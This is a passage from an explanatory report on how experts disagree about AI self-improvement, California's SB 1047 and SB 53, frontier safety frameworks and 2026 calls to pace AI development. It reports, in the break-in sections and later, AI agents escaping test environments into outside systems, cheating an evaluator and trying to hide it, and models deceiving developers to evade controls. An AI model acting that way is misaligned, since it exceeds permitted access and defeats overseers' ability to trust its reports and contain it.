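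Outsiders with only public data had good reason to doubt the speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at released models could argue that the pace had hardly changed. The acceleration becomes clear once the data include the unreleased models that Anthropic uses internally. He expects the company to be able to automate its research fully within about a year if the trend holds. People inside and outside the company were therefore reasoning from different evidence, so further debate could not resolve their disagreement.

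Anthropic's public statements did little to settle the dispute. In August the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR read the private version of the same report and calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. The public statement was accurate but gave a poor idea of how close the company was to doubling its speed. METR's finding applied only to well-specified tasks, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omitted that limit when it reported that the company was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

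A high score on the index does not guarantee good work. In November, Epoch AI gave six leading models tasks from its own staff's work. None of them, including the two at the top of its index, met the standard it sets for employees, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models the conditions under which AI progress would feed on itself. Past improvements in training methods make the next ones easier or harder to find, and they also produce more capable models, which help to find the next ones. If these two effects together mean that a 1% improvement in methods raises the rate of further improvement by more than 1%, progress speeds up even with no extra staff or chips. If the total effect is below 1%, progress fades out unless companies keep adding both.

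They estimate from the available data that each one-point rise on Epoch's index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive to pass that threshold. The actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. They call this a rough calculation and say the gain per point has been growing. They published it in September, before METR's assessment. Two of them work at METR. AI can therefore make research much faster while the process still depends on more people and chips.

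### One break-in, two readings

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing left their test environment and got into some systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. In September the UN's scientific panel devoted its first brief to the incident, which *Who Can Say No?* summarises. Nobody had directed the agents' individual steps, and the agents had also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. OpenAI's engineers noticed odd traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. The panel called the incident an early warning of one route to losing control, and said that stopping it offered no assurance about more capable systems.

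Yann LeCun blames the test environments. He told Fortune on 1 October that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" (Constantin, 2026, *'I think he's completely deluded'*). He called the incidents "totally preventable" and said many AI companies lack a basic grasp of security.

LeCun and the panel agree on nearly all the facts, including that the test environment failed. LeCun is explaining why this incident happened, while the panel is drawing a lesson about stronger systems, so both could be right. Politicians took up the incident quickly, but it gave experts little reason to change sides, because each side could have predicted it. Suppose such a break-out had a 90% chance if capable agents tend to work around their limits, and an 80% chance if companies merely build bad test environments. Someone who had thought the two explanations equally likely would now give the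 first only a 53% chance of being right.

A more informative detail is that, as far as the public account goes, nobody asked the agents to hide their cheating. This fits badly with the claim that they did exactly what they were asked. LeCun could answer that people trained them to get high scores, and that hiding the cheating served that purpose. The disagreement would then be about what counts as being asked. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) thinks the danger to computer security is now undeniable, but that people still interpret it differently depending on how much they blame the AI and how much they blame its handlers.

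After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had got into real organisations' systems. The discovery supports LeCun's view that AI companies are careless about security. But it also weakens the claim that such break-ins are preventable, since these companies had strong commercial reasons to prevent them and did not. Testing capable agents in environments that independent security experts had judged sound could show whether carelessness explains the break-ins. If agents still got out, LeCun's explanation would be much harder to defend.

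### Who predicted what

People who cannot judge the tests themselves can look at who has been right before. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025, while domain experts gave 8.6%. AI did so, and the experts had given it 3.7 times the probability, so by Bayes's theorem a reader's odds that the experts are the better guide on similar questions should rise by that factor.

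A reader who had trusted the two groups equally should now put 79% of that trust in the domain experts. A reader who had favoured the superforecasters by four to one, because of their long records, should now favour them by only 52% to 48%. If no AI had won gold, the first reader would have moved only to 52% in favour of the superforecasters, because both groups had expected that outcome.

One event should not settle the matter, because events to which a perfect forecaster gives 2.3% still happen about once in 43 times. The experts were also wrong, though by less. Even prominent people who warn about AI risk had thought it unlikely that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for decades that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, put the chance above 16%, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano put it below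 8%. Yudkowsky's forecast was the best of these, but it is evidence about his judgment of AI's progress in mathematics and only very weak evidence about whether AI will kill anyone.

Every camp has famous misses.

| Who | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus, sceptic, 2022 | Deep learning was hitting a wall | Capabilities rose quickly for the next four years |
| LeCun, sceptic on language models, 2022 | Text alone would never teach a model that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Language models soon answered such questions correctly |
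| Herbert Simon, AI pioneer and booster, 1965 | Machines would do any work a person can within twenty years | They did not |
| Elon Musk, head of an AI company, 2024 | AI would probably be smarter than any single person by the end of 2025 | Models at that date still failed at many things people find easy |
| Geoffrey Hinton, then an enthusiast, 2016 | Within five years AI would read scans better than radiologists, so hospitals should stop training them | Hospitals still need radiologists |
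| Dario Amodei, warner, March 2025 | AI would write 90% of code within three to six months | This was not true of the industry that September, though it was true of many firms by 2026 |
| OpenAI, 2019 | The full version of its GPT-2 model might be too dangerous to release | It released the model nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse |

In this table, the sceptics were wrong about what models can do, while boosters and warners were mostly wrong about how soon people would put AI to use or how much harm it would cause. Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario fits the same pattern, since it got the technology right and the social effects wrong. But the pattern is only suggestive, because the table is a selection of memorable errors and leaves out correct predictions, such as Marcus's in 2022 that GPT-4 would still make things up. People who avoid dates and numbers never appear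 in such lists, so their judgment looks better than it is.

People who warn about AI have sometimes underestimated its progress too. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who takes rapid self-improvement seriously, expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and Mowshowitz reports that METR's own staff had not expected a substantial acceleration. Their surprise makes METR's finding more credible, because they were not looking for it. AI researchers in general have also underestimated progress. According to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, those who answered the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave even odds that AI would be able to download and adapt an open language model unaided by 2028. In November 2026 Conitzer reported that he had typed one general request, as an ordinary user, and the AI had trained a small language model from scratch without help, though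 the result was poor.

Some experts do change their minds in public. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports on experts who now think superintelligence could arrive as soon as 2027. Such reversals would be easier to learn from if more people wrote down beforehand what would change their minds.

### Disputes that ended

Evidence could settle the dispute over AI's mathematical ability because a proof checker, a program that verifies each logical step, works the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the proof. People can trust the result without first deciding whether the AI is intelligent, which avoids the regress. A proof also ended the argument about Apple's river puzzles, since mathematicians already knew that six pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three.

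The dispute over LeCun's claim about the table ended because anyone could type the question into a chatbot and read the answer. The argument about whether GPT-2 was too dangerous to publish ended without proof, after OpenAI released the model and nothing dramatic happened. The Tower of Hanoi dispute also faded, as researchers moved on to newer models without ever agreeing on whether those of 2025 could reason.

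The dispute over self-improvement could partly close in the same way as the one over mathematics. Owen and Bye plan to expand their test and repeat it. If a model working alone matched several human inventions it had never seen, and other laboratories confirmed that the methods worked, few experts could still deny that AI can do original AI research. Another failure would settle much less, because people who expect rapid progress could blame the computing budget or point to an unreleased model the testers could not try.

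## Expert authority in California's AI laws

Legislators often have to vote before experts have conclusive evidence. In 2024, California legislators had to decide whether to regulate AI models to prevent disasters of a kind nobody had yet seen, and people on both sides answered doubts by naming famous computer scientists who agreed with them.

### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement the year before, co-sponsored the bill through its lobbying arm. The bill, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and over $100 million of computing power to train, and models made by fine-tuning one of these at a cost of more than $10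 million.

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write and publish safety rules and be able to shut down every copy it controlled. Before release, it would have had to test the model for "critical harm". This included mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Developers could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

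Developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. If a violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat of harm, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30% for a repeat violation. No company would have needed a licence.

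### What the experts claimed

The best-known appeal for the bill was the *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* of 7 August 2024. Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley and Lawrence Lessig a law professor at Harvard. The bill's opponents included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist; Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's main neural-network research team; and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor often called the "godmother of AI".

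| | About AI | About the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton, Bengio, Russell | Some catastrophic risks could emerge within years | It is the "bare minimum", and spares all but the largest start-ups |
| LeCun | Fears of existential risk are an illusion | It regulates research, when governments should regulate uses |
| Ng | He does not see how AI could cause extinction | It treats a general technology as if it were one dangerous product |
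| Li | No forecast | It punishes developers for other people's misuse and discourages them from sharing models |

Li could have accepted every forecast in the professors' letter and still opposed the bill. In *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm…* (*Fortune*, 6 August 2024), she worried mainly about open models, which anyone can download and change. She wrote that the bill would require a "kill switch" in every large model, and that programmers would therefore fear losing whatever they had built on one.

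She was wrong about the shutdown rule, which applied only to copies of a model under the developer's control, as Bengio (2024) pointed out in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*. The California State Assembly's analysts read the rule the same way and called the bill's requirements "not onerous".

Li's argument about liability was stronger. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm from modified copies of their models as well as the originals. Anyone who downloads a model can train its safeguards away, so a cautious company might have stopped publishing its strongest models. Bengio answered that nobody can take back an open model once it is released, and that the public, not the most reckless company, should decide how much risk to accept.

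That disagreement is partly about values, but it also depends on what the models can do. If open models can give little help to someone building a weapon, discouraging them sacrifices a lot and protects nobody. The professors predicted that the folly of rejecting the bill would become more evident within a year, when the next generation of models arrived. The safeguards against biological weapons that OpenAI and Anthropic added in 2025 suggest they were partly right.

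Much of the dispute was about how a start-up or a court would respond to a liability rule. The computer scientists on both sides knew how neural networks learn, but that gave them no special insight into this question.

### From a magazine article to Congress

The California Chamber of Commerce promoted Li's article the next day in *'Godmother of AI' Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation*. The same day, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill. Her letter (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024) resembles Li's article. Lofgren and Li both predicted that kill switches would ruin the businesses and communities that grow up around open models, and both complained that the bill ignored deepfakes and discrimination. But Lofgren did not name Li, and she was probably already drafting her footnoted letter before the article appeared,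 so the resemblance is only weak evidence that Li influenced her.

On 15 August Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in Congress asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. A day later Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". She clearly drew on Li, whom she cited as California's leading AI academic. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce then cited Lofgren's letter in its own request for a veto. Newsom was therefore hearing much the same case from a professor, several politicians and business lobbies who had not reached their judgments independently.

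In a second letter, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) also drew on capability sceptics, citing testimony by the linguist Emily Bender against the bill's assumptions. They added that statistical analysis had "debunked" a report of emergent abilities and sparks of general intelligence in language models. The paper they cited, by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, does not support that claim. It showed that abilities which seem to appear suddenly as models grow often improve smoothly when scored differently. Smooth improvement would make dangerous abilities easier to predict, which is a reason to test models.

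Supporters of the bill complained that *Fortune*'s note about Li did not mention her start-up, World Labs. Fortune (2024) reported after the veto that World Labs had raised $230 million. Its main backers included Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that led much of the campaign against the bill. A young company with that budget was unlikely to train a $100 million model soon, so Li's direct interest was small, but readers should have been able to judge this for themselves.

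The bill's supporters had interests too. *Fortune* disclosed that Wiener's office had helped arrange Bengio's article. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded a company that tests AI models, and gave up his stake after critics said the company might profit from the bill. Albergotti (2024) reported in *The brewing storm over California's AI bill* that Hendrycks was also advising Elon Musk's AI company.

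### Newsom's veto

Wiener accepted amendments in August, many of them at Anthropic's request. They removed a proposed state agency and limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm occurred. The Assembly then passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9.

Newsom had a month to decide whether to sign the bill. In mid-September, two leaders in the field argued about it in front of him backstage at a conference. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) quotes him describing the exchange as "'absolutely,' 'absolutely not' and back and forth." He also called it the sort of bill where a decision depends on how persuasive the last caller was.

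Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, published in the California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might prove as dangerous, and so could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a risky setting, and that it was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", meaning a study of how fast AI is improving and where that leads.

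Newsom did not adopt the sceptics' view of AI. He wrote that its capabilities were growing at an impressive pace, that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that the state might have to act alone if Congress did not. He disagreed on the last point with Lofgren, who wanted to leave the matter to the federal government.

Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) attributes the veto to industry pressure, one of several rival explanations. Google and Facebook together spent nearly $800,000 lobbying the state in the first half of 2024, on this bill and dozens of other measures. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* reports that Andreessen Horowitz hired a confidant of Newsom's as a lobbyist. The companies clearly had motive and access, which this explanation requires but which don't prove it. Newsom also signed 17 other AI bills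 around that time, including one that makes developers publish information about their training data, as well as a law on addictive social media feeds that technology trade groups opposed. No record has emerged of him vetoing SB 1047 at a donor's request.

Conflict between Democrats and Republicans is a weaker explanation, because Democratic legislators had passed the bill easily. Conflict among Democrats fits better. Pelosi's opposition made a veto safer for a governor with national ambitions, and the veto message shows a trace of Lofgren's influence. Her letter of 7 August supported rules "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", and Newsom used the same eight words in his veto. The phrase could come from a common source, but his staff had probably read her letter. That would show where they found some of their wording, but not that she changed his mind, since people also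 look for arguments after they have decided.

The flaws Newsom cited are the hardest to accept at face value. Mowshowitz (2024), in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, points out that Newsom had earlier worried about the bill's chilling effect on small developers, and then rejected it for leaving small models out. A year later he signed SB 53, which also applied only to large models and used the same computing threshold. Unless he changed his mind in between, this objection was not decisive.

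SB 53 dropped SB 1047's liability provisions and its ban on releasing risky models, neither of which Governor Newsom had mentioned in his veto message. He may have thought those were the bill's real flaws, or companies may have persuaded him, and SB 53 is equally consistent with both explanations. The experts' disagreement made the veto easier to defend, but it is less clear that the disagreement caused the veto, because companies would have fought the bill even if all the experts had supported it.

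### The argument for waiting

Lofgren and Newsom both asked for rules based on evidence. Lofgren's version is the fuller one, and it needs five premises.

1. Nobody has reliable tests of whether a model could cause a catastrophe.
2. A law that depends on such tests would hold companies to standards that do not exist.
3. There is little evidence of mass-casualty harm from AI, and plenty of discrimination and deepfakes.
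4. Strict rules would do damage at once, especially to open models and small firms.
5. Good evidence about the severe risks will arrive in time to act on it.

Lofgren's conclusion is that legislators should study the severe risks and regulate the demonstrated ones now. She gave reasons for the first four premises. She did not state the fifth, but the argument fails without it, because studying a danger is no use if the disaster comes first.

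In 2024 there were no reliable tests for the dangers in question, and that is still largely true. Without such tests, a lack of evidence for a danger is not very reassuring. The claim that evidence is lacking has also weakened since companies warned about biological weapons in 2025. The lack of standards is a fair objection to heavy penalties, but it has less force against a duty to run the best available tests and publish the results, which would help to create those standards.

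In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue against the fifth premise. Companies control the models and choose which risks to study and which results to publish. If lawmakers demand strong evidence before they act, companies benefit from not investigating risks. Casper and colleagues compare this with tobacco companies in the 1960s and oil companies in the 1980s, which asked for more proof while controlling much of the evidence. They conclude that the first rules should aim to produce evidence, and list 15 goals, including model registration, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

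Outsiders found much of the evidence on bias and deepfakes without a disclosure law, and forced disclosure costs money and can mislead. But outsiders can only test what a company lets them use. Even when a company invites inspectors in, the public depends on its goodwill, as when Anthropic redacted METR's best evidence. The objection to waiting is therefore a good case for compulsory disclosure. It does not justify the liability in SB 1047 or its ban on risky releases, which need some evidence that the risk is real.

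### Newsom's experts and SB 53

On the day of the veto, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), from the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, named three people to help write better rules: Li, Berkeley computing dean Jennifer Tour Chayes, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Mowshowitz took Li's appointment as a sign that Andreessen Horowitz had got its way.

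The group's conclusions were less friendly to the bill's opponents than he feared. It published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 responses and finished *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) in June. The report took no position on any particular bill, but it recommended that developers disclose their safety practices, that outsiders check them, and that the state protect whistleblowers and collect incident reports. It also rejected the narrow reading of "evidence", arguing that legislators may rely on modelling and on experience with other industries, just as people knew what a nuclear weapon would do to a city before anyone had dropped one. Like Casper and colleagues, the group used tobacco and oil companies as warnings.

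Wiener had begun 2025 with a modest bill, SB 53, that protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing centre. In July he added disclosure duties based on the group's report. The California State Assembly's committee analysis ties further amendments to the report, and the law's preamble mentions the group. These links to the report and the group are much stronger evidence of experts shaping a law than anything about the veto. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed the first one.

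| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing | Over 10²⁶ operations; most duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety rules | Write, publish and follow them, and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Write, publish and follow them |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
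| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down copies it controls | No requirement |
| Incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Whistleblowers | Protects all employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Protects mainly staff who work on safety risks |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of the model's computing, 30% for a repeat | $1 million per violation |

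SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $50 million for a first violation involving a model that cost $500 million in computing power. SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million, which is less than a day's revenue for the smallest company that must follow all its rules.

SB 53 does improve on the older bill by requiring large developers to regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use only inside the company. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that such models matter a great deal. The law also addresses Lofgren's strongest objection to the older bill, because it doesn't ask courts to decide what counts as reasonable care in a field without agreed tests.

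Other cuts had no basis in expert findings. The working group had recommended outside checks, and an earlier version of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed them before the final vote. Companies' dislike of audits explains the removal. The dispute therefore improved the reasons behind the law and helped it pass, but the law lost most of its force in the process. KQED reported that Gary Marcus already thought SB 1047 had been so diluted that its value was mainly symbolic, and SB 53 is considerably weaker.

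### SB 53 in its first year

The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and Anthropic and other companies published frameworks for complying with it. New York passed a similar law with a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents, while federal politicians tried to override such state laws.

In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation, alleging that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards required by its own published rules. OpenAI, which had rated the model a high risk for cybersecurity, replied that the wording of the rules was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods. The case exposes a weakness in requiring companies to follow their own rules. Vague promises are harder to break, so the law gives companies some reason to promise less.

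The break-ins by AI agents that summer raised the question of what counts as an incident under SB 53. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls counts only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents had cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, so lawyers could argue either way about whether their conduct qualified.

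SB 1047 would have counted a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" as a safety incident if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Under that definition, LeCun's claim that the agents did exactly what people had asked would also have been a legal defence.

California keeps companies' incident reports confidential. The state's emergency services office does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until January 2027, so after nearly a year the public cannot tell from state records whether any company has reported anything.

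## How AI companies use and respond to the dispute

California's law makes large AI companies follow safety rules that they write themselves, and most of them had written such rules before any law required it. These safety frameworks link dangerous capabilities to safeguards, so people who disagree about the future of AI can work under one policy. One researcher may expect superintelligence by 2028 while a colleague thinks it is decades away, but both can agree that if a model proves able to help a beginner make a biological weapon, nobody should release it without strong protections. They differ on whether the rule will matter soon or have little effect for years.

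### A threshold, a test and a safeguard

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, with a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each. A model reaches High in biology if it can give people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI compares that help with what the tools available in 2021 could provide.

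OpenAI first tests a model with automated questions. If the model does well, experts run slower tests in which they try to get dangerous help from it. A committee of employees reviews the results and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide. They are not allowed to release a High model until it has adequate safeguards, such as software that blocks dangerous conversations as they happen and better protection against theft. A Critical model needs safeguards during development too.

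OpenAI first applied its High safeguards for biology in July 2025, to ChatGPT Agent. The company had no definite evidence that the model had crossed the threshold, but applied the safeguards as a precaution. It therefore did not have to settle whether Yann LeCun was right that language models add little to what a library offers.

The Critical threshold for self-improvement works in a similar way. A model can reach it by producing an advance as large as the step between two generations of OpenAI's models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI would then have to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, and would not have been surprised by a threefold speed-up. These figures use a different baseline from OpenAI's, but both are well short of fivefold.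 People who disagree about whether progress will ever become five times as fast can still accept the rule.

Critics object that companies can move a threshold when their models get close to it, and Anthropic's record supports them. In May 2025, about a week before it released its first model under a stricter grade of security, Anthropic stopped requiring that grade to protect against sophisticated insiders. In February 2026 it dropped a 2023 promise to stop training more capable models if it could not ensure adequate safeguards, arguing that stopping alone would let less careful rivals take the lead. OpenAI's framework also lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protections.

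Early thresholds were guesses, and it can be right to revise them. The biologists at Asilomar called their own containment grades interim, and the NIH relaxed its rules as evidence came in. But an NIH committee made those changes in public after experiments on the hazards, whereas an AI company changes its own rules just when they are about to constrain it. California's law requires companies to publish any material change to a framework, with a justification, within 30 days, but it does not let outsiders stop the change.

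### The calls to slow down

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,171 of them eventually signed, including Dario Amodei and the top scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. They wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, whereas the 2023 pause letter had asked for an immediate halt. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement, but 267 of the 1,134 people who signed it on the first day withheld their names from the public list.

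Critics accused the signatories of seeking to shape the rules that would bind them and of being naive about China, according to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief. They also asked why an industry needed Washington's help to stop work it could stop by itself. One answer is that a company pausing alone falls behind while its rivals carry on, so the world is no safer. That is a reason not to halt completely, but it does not excuse companies from taking smaller steps on their own.

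By early September some insiders wanted companies to slow down without waiting for governments. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. In a passage that Sloan (2026) quoted in *Pacing consensus* on 6 September, he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. Jacob Coxon, who worked on the first stage of model training, resigned from Anthropic and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, stayed but said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, as *Who Can Say No?* recounts.

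In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) wanted a slowdown because AI's help had made progress drastically faster since about the summer and because OpenAI's agents had broken into other systems. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling strong ones. Today's models provide plenty of evidence about this, so he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

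Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. He also proposed that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators access. Sam Altman agreed within hours and promised to do the same at OpenAI, while Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said the direction was right but the details still needed work. President Trump rejected the idea within days, and by 17 September neither Altman nor Musk had publicly defended it, according to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026).

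### Nvidia's objection

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, opposed the slowdown. "Run as fast as you can," he said at a San Francisco conference on 15 September, according to a Guardian report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Jeong (2026) gives Huang's reasons in a Korean article titled, in translation, *"Pace AI" vs "Solve It with Technology"*. Huang called safety an engineering problem, denied that it requires slower development, and wanted no new laws. He said companies with good test facilities can manage the risks and can decline to release anything they have not shown to be safe.

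Huang said there was a "0% chance" of AI doomsday and suggested that the AI leaders who spread such fears had ulterior motives (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). Weeks earlier, he had said that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). No evidence could change a probability of literally zero, so Huang probably meant that the danger is too small to plan for.

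His argument about engineering is better and resembles LeCun's complaint about badly built test environments. But holding back unsafe products would not have prevented the break-ins of summer 2026, because OpenAI was still training and testing the agents that caused them.

Huang and Amodei both have commercial interests in how fast AI develops. Huang's company sells more chips when AI developers hurry. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, called for everyone to slow down. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asks whether the industry should police itself. Amodei wrote that developers would keep their commercial advantage under coordinated pacing. At the San Francisco conference, he added that people were using only 5 to 10% of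 the potential value of existing AI, so business could keep growing while capabilities grew more slowly.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its employees, and compared them with the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have less freedom to publish. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which study AI safety or the inner workings of models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

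Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report on the pace of Anthropic's research. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the missing information. Readers therefore know that most of the strongest evidence is absent, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it.

Bank examiners work for an agency that can order a bank to change, but the evaluators can only observe and warn, as *Who Can Say No?* points out. Bank supervision began as an agreement among banks before legislators made it compulsory, so the evaluators' weak position need not be permanent. The same paper proposes that companies report how many decisions they changed after someone challenged them, and whether anyone has ever used or tested the power to stop a project. This information would show an evaluator's influence much better than the number of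 desks a company provides.

Companies have also begun to publish figures that evaluators could check. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures for how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. If evaluators can confirm these figures, both sides of the dispute could use them as evidence.

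### Perplexity as a speed limit

In November Pachocki published a measure of OpenAI's progress going back to GPT-3.5 and proposed that companies use it to set shared limits (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A company would promise not to cross each limit until it had reached a certain milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. The plan is structured like a safety framework, but its limits are based on general ability rather than a particular danger.

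The measure, called perplexity, describes how well a model predicts text. Before each token, the model gives a probability to every possible next one. Suppose it reads a text of four tokens and gives the ones that actually come probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Multiplied together these make 1/256, and the fourth root of that is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse, 4, which means the model was on average as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely options. For a text of N tokens the formula is:

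perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Researchers usually report its natural logarithm, called the loss, which is about 1.39 here. Lower is better. Predicting text well can require a lot of understanding, since a model that can guess the last line of a proof has probably followed the argument.

Perplexity is one continuous number, and developers can calculate it before they do any further training. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) doubted that it was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than computing power. Developers now get much more out of the same chips. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. California's law applies only to models that took more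 than that, so it may not cover some of the most capable ones.

Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but he had three objections to basing limits on perplexity. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In the later stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for good results, which teaches it many of its useful skills, such as writing code and solving scientific problems. A limit on perplexity would miss much of this capability. Companies could also game the limit, for example by training on text that closely resembles the test. And they would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which the limit does not restrict.

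That last objection may be the most serious. OpenAI's agents cheated to score higher on a test, and training that rewards high scores could encourage such cheating. A limit that pushed companies towards more of that training could make models slower to learn about the world but more inclined to cheat. Pachocki's plan allows for other measurements alongside perplexity, so the two scientists differ mainly over how much to rely on perplexity. Both had signed the July statement.

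On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon discover how hard it is to pace the technology, let alone get every frontier developer to agree on how.

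### Doubts about unreleased models

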